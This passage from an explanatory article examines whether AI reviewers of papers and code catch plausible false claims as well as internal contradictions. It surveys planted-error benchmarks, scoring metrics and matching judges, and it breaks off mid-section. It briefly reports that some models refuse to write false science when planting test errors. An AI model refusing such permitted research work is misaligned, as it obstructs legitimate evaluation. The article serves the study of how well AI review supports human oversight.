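# Whether AI reviewers catch plausible false claims as well as contradictions

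## Contradictions, plausible falsehoods and what it takes to catch each

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, used to find faults in finished work. The work may be a research paper, a business report, a change to a computer program, or the result of a task done by another AI system. One party hands over this "delivered work" as finished, and another wants to rely on it without redoing it. The reviewer returns comments, a pass-or-fail verdict, or both.

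Some errors in delivered work can be detected because they contradict another passage in the same document. Others sound true, and nothing in the document contradicts them. A reviewer could be very good at finding contradictions and poor at finding plausible false claims, and its approval of a document would not show whether it can catch both.

### Where AI reviewers work, and who relies on them

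*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2023 and 2024 and describes a phase of coexistence, in which automated review assists human reviewers. The practice has since grown a good deal. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, ran its reviewing between August and November 2025 and gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers in full review one labelled AI review and at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The AI review carried no score and replaced no human reviewer. The system reviewed each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), using a Python interpreter to test mathematics and code and a web search to find related literature. It then criticised and revised its own draft.

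Other venues have been more cautious. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 submissions according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models as an aid to understanding and polishing or could not use them at all. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking a no-AI rule that the reviewers had accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a result. Unofficial use is hard to count. Pangram Labs estimated that about 21% of reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026, were fully AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites this figure but notes that it has not been peer reviewed.

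AI code review is now routine. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the platform, and that more than 12,000 organisations run it on every proposed change. Much of the code under review now comes from AI agents. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which an agent edits files, runs some checks and returns its change with a confident summary, and the user has to decide whether the change does what they asked for. A second model can make an initial assessment for the user. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) mentions one agent system, Trust My Bot, in which every change must first pass an AI reviewer.

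Few of these reviewers make the final decision, but people still rely on them. At AAAI-26, the senior committee members who helped decide which papers went forward could read the AI review along with the human ones. GitHub reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, and considers this preferable to noise. That may well be right, but when Copilot makes no comment, the developer cannot tell whether the change is sound or Copilot missed a fault. Some developers do not engage with the review at all, and GitHub now counts them separately (*Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users*, 2026).

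The kind of error a reviewer misses matters as much as how many it misses. A careful reader can still catch a missed contradiction, because both conflicting passages are in the document. But readers have the same reasons as the reviewer to believe a plausible falsehood, and can only catch it by checking something outside the document, which is work the review was supposed to save them.

In an invented example, a draft contains ten contradictions and ten plausible falsehoods. The reviewer reports nine of the contradictions and two of the falsehoods, and the author corrects all eleven. Nine errors remain, and eight of them are plausible falsehoods. A reader with nothing but the draft could in principle have found half of its errors before the review, but could now find only one of the remaining nine. The draft has improved, but it has also lost most of the contradictions that could have alerted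 a reader to be careful. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, list false confidence as a risk of using such tools at scale when they detect some types of error much better than others.

### One trial report in five versions

A report on a clinical trial of a drug meant to prevent relapse might include a table showing 48 relapses among 240 patients, which is 20%. Five versions of this report could be identical except for one false statement in the text of each.

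- (a) The text gives the relapse rate as 30%.
- (b) The text gives the relapse rate as 20.4%.
- (c) The text cites an earlier trial and gives its relapse rate as 24%. The earlier trial found 18%.
- (d) The text gives a wrong but believable year for the drug's approval.
- (e) The text puts the enrolment of the earlier trial at two billion patients.

To catch the 30% in version (a), a reviewer only has to compare the sentence with the table, which may be several pages away. This is a flat contradiction, meaning that another passage of the same work plainly refutes the claim.

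The table refutes the 20.4% in version (b) just as surely, but a reviewer has to do the division to see it. Dividing 48 by 240 gives exactly 20%, so rounding can't explain the difference. A count of 49 relapses would give 20.4%, so the figure looks like a leftover from an earlier count, but most people wouldn't notice it.

The 24% rate in version (c) is consistent with the trial's own 20%, so the reviewer has to open the earlier trial to find the correct rate of 18%. The error matters because it makes the new result look like an improvement, when compared with the correct rate it looks like a step back. The wrong approval year in version (d) is also consistent with the rest of the text, though a reviewer might know the right year or find it in a regulator's records. Both errors are plausible falsehoods, meaning false claims that read as true and that nothing in the work refutes.

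Any reader would see that the two billion patients in version (e) must be wrong, because no trial has enrolled a quarter of the world's population. But nothing else in the trial report contradicts the number. Readers can reject it because they already know roughly how many people there are in the world.

These cases differ in how plausible the error looks and in whether the evidence against it lies inside or outside the work. People often treat these two distinctions as one. "Plausible" here means plausible to someone who has read the whole work with ordinary care but has not recalculated anything or looked anything up. Outside evidence exists only beyond the work, in a cited source, general knowledge, the result of running a program, or the record of what an agent did.

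| | Inside evidence | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looks wrong | (a) 30% | (e) two billion patients |
| Looks right | (b) 20.4% | (c) 24% instead of 18%; (d) wrong approval year |

The terms "flat contradiction" and "plausible falsehood" cover only two of the four cells. They leave out the 20.4% figure, which seems true but contradicts the table, and the claim of two billion patients, which nobody would believe but which contradicts nothing in the work.

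The gap makes it hard to know why a reviewer fails. Suppose a test contains only errors like the 30% and errors like the misquoted 24%, and a reviewer catches the first kind but misses the second. The reviewer may have found the 24% too ordinary to question, or may have questioned it but had no copy of the earlier trial. The test result fits both explanations, and they call for different remedies. Telling the reviewer to distrust every number could help if the 24% looked too ordinary, but would do little if the reviewer lacked the cited paper.

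Errors of the other two sorts help to separate the explanations. A reviewer that misses the 20.4% had access to the table, so lack of access cannot be the reason. A reviewer that catches the two billion patients can use at least some evidence from outside the document. Neither inference is conclusive. For example, checking the 20.4% requires a calculation that checking the 30% does not, so a reviewer might miss it either because it skipped the arithmetic or because the number looks plausible.

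How hard it is to get outside evidence also varies widely and depends on the reviewer. Zubeldia and colleagues sorted false statements about cited papers into those that a person familiar with the field could reject without opening the paper, those that require the paper, and those that could fall into either group. A model that learned a literature in training may not need to look up a fact that another model would. Tools also matter, since a reviewer can easily find the approval year with web search but may be unable to without it.

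Guo and colleagues make a related distinction, for coding agents, between correctness and reviewability. Correctness is a property of the work, while reviewability depends on whether the evidence available to a given reviewer allows a reliable decision. Correct work can therefore be hard to review, and defective work can be easy to review. They call the agent's own text "testimony" and distinguish it from evidence that rests on a check the review process itself has run. The trial report's sentence about the 24% is likewise testimony about the earlier trial, and more detail from the same author would not change that.

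Plausibility is easy to confuse with severity. Zubeldia and colleagues grade errors as subtle, clear or blatant, but these grades don't directly measure how believable an error looks. Their blatant grade for mathematics includes the "wrong-but-plausible formula", while a simple typing error counts as subtle. Research on code also uses "plausible" in a different sense, based on test results. Shen and colleagues, for instance, call a change plausible but wrong if it passes a benchmark's tests and fails stronger ones, whether or not the code reads well.

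### How to count catches and mistakes

A reviewer can fail by missing errors or by objecting to correct work. Mahmud (2026), who studies AI review of chip designs in *RTLReviewBench*, points out that a reviewer that rejects correct designs raises so many false alarms that engineers start to ignore its warnings. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both kinds of failure, and it needs errors that are indisputably real. Experimenters usually get these by planting them or by collecting work that has failed a test.

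- A *plant* is an error that someone puts into the work on purpose, with a record of its place and nature, to see whether the reviewer reports it. Example: changing 20% to 30% in one sentence of each of 40 trial reports makes 40 plants.
- The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of known errors that the reviewer reports. Example: 26 reported out of 40 plants is 65%.
- The *false-flag share* is the share of the reviewer's flags (its claims to have found a fault) that turn out to be wrong. Example: 5 wrong flags out of 50 is 10%.
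- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects. Example: 12 rejections among 80 correct code changes is 15%.
- The *wrong-acceptance rate* is the share of faulty items that the reviewer passes. Example: 18 passes among 60 faulty code changes is 30%.

The detection rate and the false-flag share suit reviewers that write comments. A person or model, known as the matching judge, has to decide whether a comment refers to a given plant. The other two rates suit reviewers that pass or reject whole items. A low wrong-acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that a reviewer detected the faults, because it may reject a faulty item for an unrelated reason. Some reviewers, as in the set-up of Guo and colleagues, may also answer "uncertain", which neither passes nor rejects the item.

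Experimenters often check what a reviewer flags wrongly by giving it a clean copy, which is the same work without the planted errors. A clean copy may still contain the original author's mistakes, so a flag on it can be justified, and someone has to judge each one. The percentage of flags that are wrong also doesn't show how many wrong flags there are. One wrong flag out of four is 25% and ten out of 200 is 5%, but the second reviewer has given the author ten times as many wrong comments.

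"False positive rate" can mean either the false-flag share or the false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of flags on clean copies that are clearly false, which is a false-flag share. Mahmud treats "buggy" as the positive class, so the textbook false positive rate is the share of correct designs that the reviewer rejects, which is a false-alarm rate. Mahmud prefers the term "false rejection rate".

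A reviewer's false-alarm rate and false-flag share can differ widely. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 code changes, 900 correct and 100 faulty, and rejects 90 of the correct ones and 80 of the faulty ones. Its false-alarm rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. If each rejection counts as one flag, its false-flag share is 90 out of 170, or 53%. If half of the 1,000 changes were faulty instead, and the reviewer still rejected 10% of the correct changes and 80% of the faulty ones, the false-alarm rate would stay at 10%, but the false-flag share would drop to 50 out of 450, or about 11%.

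*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reverses the labels by treating correct code as the positive class, so a "false negative" is correct code that the reviewer rejects and a "false positive" is faulty code that it accepts.

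## How errors are planted and how a catch is scored

Most of the choices an experimenter makes in a planted-error test, from picking the documents to scoring the comments, can raise or lower the same reviewer's detection rate.

### From a sound document to a plant

The work in which errors are planted should contain few mistakes of its own. A reviewer gets no credit for reporting a genuine mistake by the original author, and if it may return only a few comments, that report takes up a comment that could have identified the planted error. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, therefore began with 623 papers already accepted by the ICML 2025 conference. They also wanted papers too recent for the tested models to have seen in training, since a model that remembers the original could recognise the edit. Recent papers are less of a safeguard if the reviewer can search the web, because a system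 could find the original online and compare the two versions, as Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) concede in *Beyond Imitation*.

The next choice is which claim to falsify. Teo and colleagues first picked sentences at random and had a model rewrite the paragraph around each one. Some edits changed a claim in the abstract and others a minor implementation detail, so it made little sense to count them equally. They then had a model map each paper as a network linking its main claims to the evidence and methods behind them, and planted one contradiction at each distance from a main claim. This produced 1,164 altered versions of 257 papers. Zubeldia and colleagues instead used a fixed list of 33 kinds of error. They spread twelve errors across three copies of each paper, because a single copy with all twelve would be unlike most real papers.

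A person or a model can write the planted errors. In an early test that Xi and colleagues describe, Liu and Shah put one error by hand into each of 13 papers. Models can write thousands, although some occasionally refuse to produce false science. Another method is to delete text. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) first planted errors that the models caught immediately, then made the test harder, partly by removing text such as the sentence in a psychology paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. But a deletion leaves no false sentence, so the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A low score on deletions is therefore weak evidence about how well reviewers catch plausible false claims.

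An edit does not always produce an error, so someone has to confirm that the result is false. Zubeldia and colleagues used a program that accepts an edit only if the old text occurs exactly once, the new text differs from it, the citations stay the same and the document still compiles. These checks confirm that the text was changed, but not that the new sentence is wrong. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a model to look for evidence that contradicts each edit. When one of the researchers audited 40 of the remaining edits by hand, 33 were valid errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. One problem was that some edits were unsupported but not provably wrong. If the five ambiguous edits were not errors either, a reviewer that reported every real error and nothing else would score 82.5%.

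An edit is easiest to prove false when another passage refutes it, so strict confirmation favours contradictions over plausible falsehoods. In the trial report from the previous section, only the earlier trial can confirm that its relapse rate was 18% and not 24%. If the report mentions that rate twice, the planter must change both mentions to make a plausible falsehood, because changing only one creates a contradiction. Xi and colleagues let their planting models change several passages for one error to keep the paper coherent.

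The experimenter then gives the altered work to the reviewer without mentioning the planted error. A reviewer told that the work contains an error can keep searching until it finds one, and people who rely on reviews in practice can't give it that hint.

### When the wording gives a plant away

A reviewer may also object to a planted sentence because it reads badly, in which case the detection rate overstates how well the reviewer recognises false claims. To check for this, experimenters ask people whether the planted sentences read naturally, as Teo and colleagues did for 50 of their contradictions.

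Such ratings mean more when the raters also see real errors. In *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark for correcting errors of language and fact in professional Chinese writing, two people labelled 200 planted and 200 real errors, with the same mix of error types in both groups, as natural or artificial. Each rater called 71.5% of the planted errors natural, while one called 89.5% of the real errors natural and the other 79.5%. The planted errors therefore looked less natural by 18 percentage points for one rater and 8 for the other, which is a smaller problem than would be suggested by only knowing that the raters called 28.5% of the planted errors artificial.

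Human raters looking for awkward wording may miss a change of style that a model reacts to. A more direct check would be to have the model that plants the errors rewrite some true sentences while keeping them true, and count how often the reviewer objects to them.

### The FLAWS benchmark

Xi and colleagues built FLAWS to test whether models can find errors that undermine a paper's main claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 planted the errors, working separately. Each model read a paper's source file, listed the paper's major falsifiable claims, and wrote an edit to undermine each one. The researchers instructed the models to make each error a conceptual mistake that a real author might make, that leaves the paper coherent, and that a reader can identify from the text alone, though preferably only with graduate-level knowledge.

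One of the papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding for each other's submissions. The conference in the study assigns papers using a score based on each submission's similarity to the reviewer's own work, and a bid doubles that score. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. For a similarity of 0.52, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but after the edit it raises the score only to 0.36. The paper still reports that undetected colluders could get up to 30% of the submissions they were after, which is hard to believe if bids count for so little. The new formula looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to work out what it implies for the results. This planted error is more like the 20.4% in version (b) of the trial report than the 30% in version (a).

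Xi and colleagues then filtered the planted errors. A fresh copy of the planting model first discarded edits that introduced no real error. It then predicted whether a model reviewing the PDF would find the error easily, which the prompt defined as more than around 20% of the time. Xi and colleagues did not measure the actual detection rate at this stage. Finally, the planting model searched the altered source after being told that someone had tried to break a claim, and Xi and colleagues discarded every planted error it found. They lost others for technical reasons.

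| Plants left after each step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planting model writes the edits | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Filter for edits without a real error | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Forecast of difficulty | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Search for the original passage in the source | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Planting model's own search for errors | 1,560 | 632 |
| Compilation of the PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Random choice of one plant per paper | 448 | 265 |

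The last row totals 713 paper-error pairs. Human annotators examined 118 of the planted errors and accepted 110 as valid. Most of the other filtering was based on difficulty, and it removed some kinds of error more than others. Xi and colleagues compared the planted errors before and after filtering and found that the filters mainly removed trivial mathematical mistakes, direct contradictions within the paper, obviously unworkable methods and violations of well-known principles. The benchmark therefore has few direct contradictions and few claims that an expert would immediately reject.

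Five models reviewed the finished PDFs. Each was asked to quote up to ten passages containing the most serious errors, starting with the worst, and was not told that the paper had been altered. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model found within its first three and first ten passages, and breaks down the ten-passage figure by which model planted the error.

| Reviewer | First 3 | First 10 | First 10, Gemini's plants | First 10, GPT-5's plants |
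|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% | 23.4% | 13.6% |

GPT-5 scored highest, at 39.1%. Part of its lead comes from making more guesses, since it typically returned nine passages while Gemini 2.5 Pro returned four. When only the first three passages are counted, the two are just 3.5 points apart. All five models date from 2025 and have successors, so the scores do not measure what a current reviewer would catch.

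### Why the planter partly sets the score

Suppose a test has 100 plants, 60 easy and 40 hard, and a reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. That is 57 plus 10, or 67%. If the experimenter then removes 50 of the easy plants, the same reviewer catches on average 9.5 of the 10 remaining easy plants and the same 10 hard ones, which is 19.5 out of 50, or 39%. A score on filtered plants therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of all errors that a reviewer catches. These numbers are invented, and although 39% is close to GPT-5's score, that does not mean GPT-5 would have reached 67% without the filters.

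In Xi and colleagues' study, all five reviewers found fewer of the errors planted by GPT-5 than of those planted by Gemini. Xi and colleagues used a logistic regression to separate the planter's influence from the reviewer's, excluding cases where the same model planted and reviewed the error. They estimated that the odds of finding a GPT-5 error within ten guesses were about 0.6 times those for a Gemini error. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or it may only have discarded its easy ones more strictly. It rejected about four-fifths of its valid errors at the forecasting step, while Gemini rejected about one-sixth. The overall rate of 39.1% is an average over 448 errors from one model and 265 from the other, so a different mix would have given a different result.

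Keeping only the errors that one model missed also puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose reviewers A and B each catch 60 of 100 planted errors, and 40 of those are the same. If the experimenter discards everything A caught, 40 errors remain. B catches 20 of them and scores 50%, while A scores zero if it performs exactly as before, even though the two did equally well on the full set. Real models vary from run to run, which reduces the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23.4% of the errors it had been counted as missing during filtering, though the filtering used a stricter matching rule and gave the model the source file instead of the PDF.

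Zubeldia and colleagues used no such filter. Readers can compare scores within each of their severity grades, but the grades do not always track difficulty. In the machine-learning papers, their reviewers caught on average 71% of the "subtle" planted errors in the general category and 45% of the "clear" ones. Typing errors and repeated words, which count as subtle, were easier to spot than a mismatch between methods and results.

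### Deciding whether a comment is a catch

Reviewers rarely describe a planted error in the words of the answer key. If the error changes a relapse rate from 20% to 30%, and the reviewer writes that "the relapse figures need checking", it is not obvious whether that counts as a catch. With hundreds of planted errors and several reviewers, a language model usually judges whether a reviewer's comment matches an error.

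Xi and colleagues count a catch if a model judges that the reviewer's quotation matches the passage in the answer key, or if the similarity between the two texts is above 0.5. To calculate the similarity, they take the smallest number of words that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the quotation into the passage, divide it by the number of words in the longer text, and subtract the result from 1. If both texts have 20 words and 6 have to be replaced, the similarity is 0.70. For the paper on collusion, Grok 4 quoted seven passages, and the altered formula was the sixth. The judging model rejected the match, but the similarity was 0.62, so this counted as a catch.

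Under this rule, a reviewer gets credit for quoting the right passage, whatever its reason. The answer key also includes passages that the planter didn't change but that the error affects, such as the sentence about the 30% of submissions. A reviewer could quote that sentence for an unrelated reason and still get credit. The limits on the number and length of quotations make this less likely but don't rule it out.

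*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows how much the choice of matching rule can change a conclusion. In one experiment, a model looked for errors in texts from RAGTruth, a collection with marked errors, both with and without the source document. Under one rule, a small language model decided whether the complaint identified the marked error, and access to the source raised the detection rate from 65% to 91%. A second rule gave credit whenever the text the model quoted overlapped with the error. Under that rule, the same run scored 95% without the source and 92% with it, because the model quoted heavily when it lacked the source. Anyone who used only the second rule would have concluded that access to the source makes no difference.

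A judge may miss some real catches and credit some comments that have nothing to do with the planted error. The measured detection rate is therefore the true detection rate times the share of real catches the judge recognises, plus the true miss rate times the share of misses it wrongly credits. Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model, which recognised 86.8% of the real catches in their check and gave almost no false credit on unaltered papers. With such a judge, a reviewer that truly catches 60% of errors would score about 52%. The check for false credit was lenient, though, because a review of an unaltered paper has little reason to criticise the passage where the error would be planted. The judge in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), where the errors were known security flaws, was also slightly too strict. It agreed with two human experts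 on 48 of 50 findings and rejected real matches in the other two.

False credit matters most when planted errors are hard to catch, because then most results are misses. In a pilot by Xi and colleagues with 190 results, the scoring rule wrongly credited 18 of the 148 misses, or 12%. At that rate, a reviewer that found nothing would still score 12%. In a later check, only 6 of 190 misses were wrongly credited and 62 of 63 real catches were recognised, but the check left out the 32 results on which the two human annotators had disagreed, which were probably the hardest to match.

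Several judges can vote on each decision. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of one Anthropic, one OpenAI and one Google model. All three agreed at once in 93.5% of decisions, and they showed no tendency to favour reviewers from their own company. But models can agree and still be wrong. One of the researchers scored the reviews of a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel had credited a catch that the researcher rejected, so its detection rate for that paper was 34.8%, compared with 31.1% by the researcher's scoring. One person's check of one paper is thin evidence of a general bias, but a vote among the judges cannot reveal leniency that they all share.

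### How precise a detection rate is

Even with a perfect judge, a handful of plants gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer that catches 6 of 12 has a detection rate of 50%, but luck could have produced the same count for a considerably better or worse reviewer. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. For n plants and a true rate p, the standard error of the observed share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The 95% interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed share. With s for the observed share and z for 1.96, the two limits are:

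(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 out of 12, this gives 50% plus or minus 24.6 points, or about 25% to 75%. The lower limit is 25.4% because, at that true rate, the standard error would be 12.6 points, and 1.96 times that is 24.6 points, the distance from 25.4% to the observed 50%.

A second reviewer that catches 9 of the 12 has an interval from about 47% to 91%, so a test of this size could hardly distinguish the two. The formula also gives sensible intervals at the extremes. A reviewer that catches none of 12 gets an interval from 0% to 24%, whereas a simpler method that takes the standard error from the observed share would give an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. GPT-5 caught 39.1% of 713 planted errors, and with that many the interval runs only from about 36% to 43%.

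The Wilson interval treats every planted error as a separate trial. This suits a test with one error per paper better than one with twelve, because a reviewer that misunderstands a paper may miss several of its errors together. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap. They drew 15 papers at random from their 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated the detection rate. They did this 2,000 times to see how much the rate varied. Both methods measure only random sampling variation. If the planter has discarded the easy errors, or the matching judge is too generous, a larger test narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias.

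## Contradictions inside a document

In experiments, AI reviewers caught between zero and more than 70% of errors that conflict with another passage of the same document, depending on the reviewer, the instructions and the kind of contradiction. Contradictions seem like the easiest errors for an AI reviewer to catch, because it already has both passages and doesn't need a search engine or specialist knowledge, but these results only partly support that.

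### What it takes to catch one

In version (a) of the trial report, the text gives the relapse rate as 30% and the table gives it as 20%. To report the conflict, a reviewer has to recognise that both numbers describe the same quantity, still have the first available when it reads the second, compare them, and mention the conflict in its review. If the review doesn't mention the conflict, its reader can't tell which step failed. If a reviewer managed each step 80% of the time, and success at one step did not depend on the others, it would report 41% of contradictions.

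Recognising that two passages belong together is partly a search problem, because a paper with 300 statements has 44,850 pairs of statements, and very few concern the same thing. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that random pairs of text snippets almost never discuss the same subject. Its procedure for planting contradictions therefore ranks pairs by the words they share and then asks a model which subjects both snippets cover, but a reviewer starts without the resulting list.

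*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research in which human readers also struggled to detect contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially between widely separated passages. The paper distinguishes between saying that a document contradicts itself and pointing to the sentence responsible. Suppose a reviewer calls 80 of 100 contradictory documents inconsistent and picks the right sentence in 60 of those 80. It has detected 80% of the contradictory documents, but has shown what to correct in only 60% of them.

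Real contradictions often involve figures. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) contains 384 real inconsistencies from 353 papers at the ICLR conference. The most common were mismatches between a figure and the text, and conflicts within a figure. A reviewer that receives only the text can't see the figures involved.

### When broken reasoning leaves the review unchanged

The most pessimistic result comes from Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They describe a paper as a chain in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support a finding. Checking whether the conclusions follow from the results requires little beyond the paper itself. They took 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences and had GPT-4o-mini break the chain in one of three places.

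- *Finding.* The model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed a condition on the claim.
- *Conclusion.* The model added a result that the experiments had not produced. One paper reported a 5% increase in accuracy, and the altered version claimed a further improvement of 7%.
- *Result.* The model weakened or negated a result but left the conclusion in place. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

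This produced 391 altered papers. For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made another 540 versions with changes that leave the reasoning intact, such as British spelling, small language mistakes or a different layout.

Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals and the altered versions. Most were general models with a reviewing prompt, two were models trained on peer reviews, and one was a multi-agent system. Dycke and Gurevych measured how many aspects related to the research logic each review discussed, what share of its statements were positive, and what overall score it gave, but they did not check whether it mentioned the planted error. They tested whether broken reasoning shifted these measures more than the harmless edits did. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the twelve reviewers on any of the three measures.

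To check that their method could detect a reaction, they simulated a reviewer that always notices the planted error. It paraphrased an existing review, added a comment on the error and lowered the score. All three measures shifted significantly. On average, the shifts after the two kinds of edit differed by 1.7 times the standard deviation of the shifts after harmless edits, compared with 0.13 times for the best real reviewer.

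The real reviewers may still have mentioned some of the errors. The simulated reviewer starts from the same review each time, so little changes apart from the added comment and the score. Real reviewers write a new review each time, and the content varies a lot. When Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of original papers with reviews of harmlessly edited ones, only 27% to 57% of all the statements appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. If a reviewer added a comment about the planted error in one paper out of five, the average number of such comments would rise by only 0.2, and this variation could easily hide the increase.

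Scores do fall when a paper contains many errors. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted more than ten errors per paper, and the average overall score from an ordinary AI review dropped by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. If the effects simply add up, each error lowers the score by less than a tenth of a point, which a test with one error per paper could easily miss. But Tu and colleagues did not test harmless edits for comparison, so some of the drop may have come from the editing itself.

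Some of the errors that Dycke and Gurevych inserted are also not contradictions. For example, the edited paper neither supports nor refutes the invented 7% improvement, so that claim is closer to a plausible falsehood. Not every edit clearly damaged a paper, either. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits they examined did, but they often disagreed with each other. The researchers also shortened papers to the length that each model could handle effectively, so some AI reviewers may have received only one of the two conflicting passages. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, are now old.

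Dycke and Gurevych suggest that earlier studies found higher detection rates because the errors they tested could be recognised from background knowledge, such as a mistake in a well-known formula. If so, models would use facts learned in training more easily than evidence a few pages away, which is the opposite of the usual assumption. Their experiment can't confirm this because it includes no errors of that kind for comparison.

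### How often the review mentions the error

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) reused 115 papers from this collection, each with one planted error, and counted how often a review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. They compared their reviewer, ProReviewer, with three systems that prompt the large model Qwen3.5-397B and three fine-tuned versions of the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

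ProReviewer is also built on Qwen3-8B. It reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. It marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified, and uses the log to decide what to read next. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite a log entry.

| Reviewer | Finding | Result | Conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 (prompted) | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
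| TreeReview (prompted) | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| AgentReview (prompted) | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| ReviewRL (fine-tuned) | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepReview (fine-tuned) | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer (fine-tuned) | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| ProReviewer (fine-tuned) | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |

The prompted systems missed about four in five errors. This is compatible with the earlier null result, since a reviewer can mention 15% or 20% of errors without much effect on the average review. ProReviewer did best at 27%, but its six-point lead over AI-Scientist-v2 is only about seven of the 115 papers. With one trial per paper, the Wilson interval for ProReviewer's rate is 20% to 36%. Most of its lead comes from altered findings, and the two systems tied on altered conclusions.

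Fang and colleagues looked at why ProReviewer missed errors. It often overlooked numerical inconsistencies or failed to recognise that a causal claim had the wrong direction. In other cases, it recorded the error in its log but left it out of the final review. Most reviewers keep no such log, so it is hard to tell whether they never noticed an error or noticed it and left it out.

A reviewer can also miss a contradiction by misreading the document. Two people checked 172 log entries that ProReviewer had cited in its reviews and found that 87% accurately reflected the paper. One of the two main problems was that ProReviewer took numbers from the wrong row or column of a table, mostly in tables with multi-level or merged headers. If a reviewer misread the relapse rate in the trial report's table as 30%, the table would seem to confirm the false sentence.

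### Contradicting the main claim

Teo and colleagues report much higher detection rates with their own system, which outlines the main text, takes detailed notes, and then writes a review. It caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that concerned one of a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. The rate was lower for errors further from a main claim in the team's network of claims and evidence.

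The 70% is the share of errors that at least one of four reviews caught. If the reviews were independent, each would need to catch only 26% of errors, because 1 − 0.74⁴ is 0.70. Reviews by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so a single review probably catches more than 26%, though still below 70%. When Teo and colleagues compared single reviews, their system still led the others by more than 20 points on average across the benchmark.

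Some of the lead comes from the choice of model. Their system used Claude Sonnet 4, while the systems they compared it with used GPT models. When they switched one of the other systems to Claude, it caught considerably more errors, though their own system still did better. They also stopped cutting long papers short for this test, so access to the whole text may explain part of the improvement.

It is less clear why errors near the main claim are easier to catch. Reviewers may check main claims more carefully, or they may notice contradictions in minor details but consider them too unimportant to report. Papers also tend to repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so changing a claim in one place can make it conflict with several other passages.

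The wording of the planted errors may also have made them easier to catch. People who rated 50 of them judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

On real papers withdrawn by their authors, the same system raised a concern similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of cases and matched it exactly in 16%. The strict count rejected some reasonable catches, such as a review that said the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was not convincingly established, when the paper had been withdrawn for a flaw in Lemma 9. The fall from over 70% reflects the subject and type of error as well as the difference between planted and real errors. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, outside the system's usual subject, and a flawed proof need not contradict anything else in the paper.

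### Looking for errors across sections

In the main tests by Tu and colleagues, the reviewers only had to list errors. Language models planted the errors in 220 papers that three AI conferences had selected for talks in 2025. The researchers sorted the errors into eight types and separately marked those that a reviewer can't confirm by reading only one section.

They compared several ways of reading a paper. A reviewer could read the whole paper in one pass, or read each section separately, with or without a shared "global memory" of the full document. In the most thorough version, several specialised agents worked through a list of tasks covering different sections. The table shows the share of planted errors found in the papers from one of the conferences.

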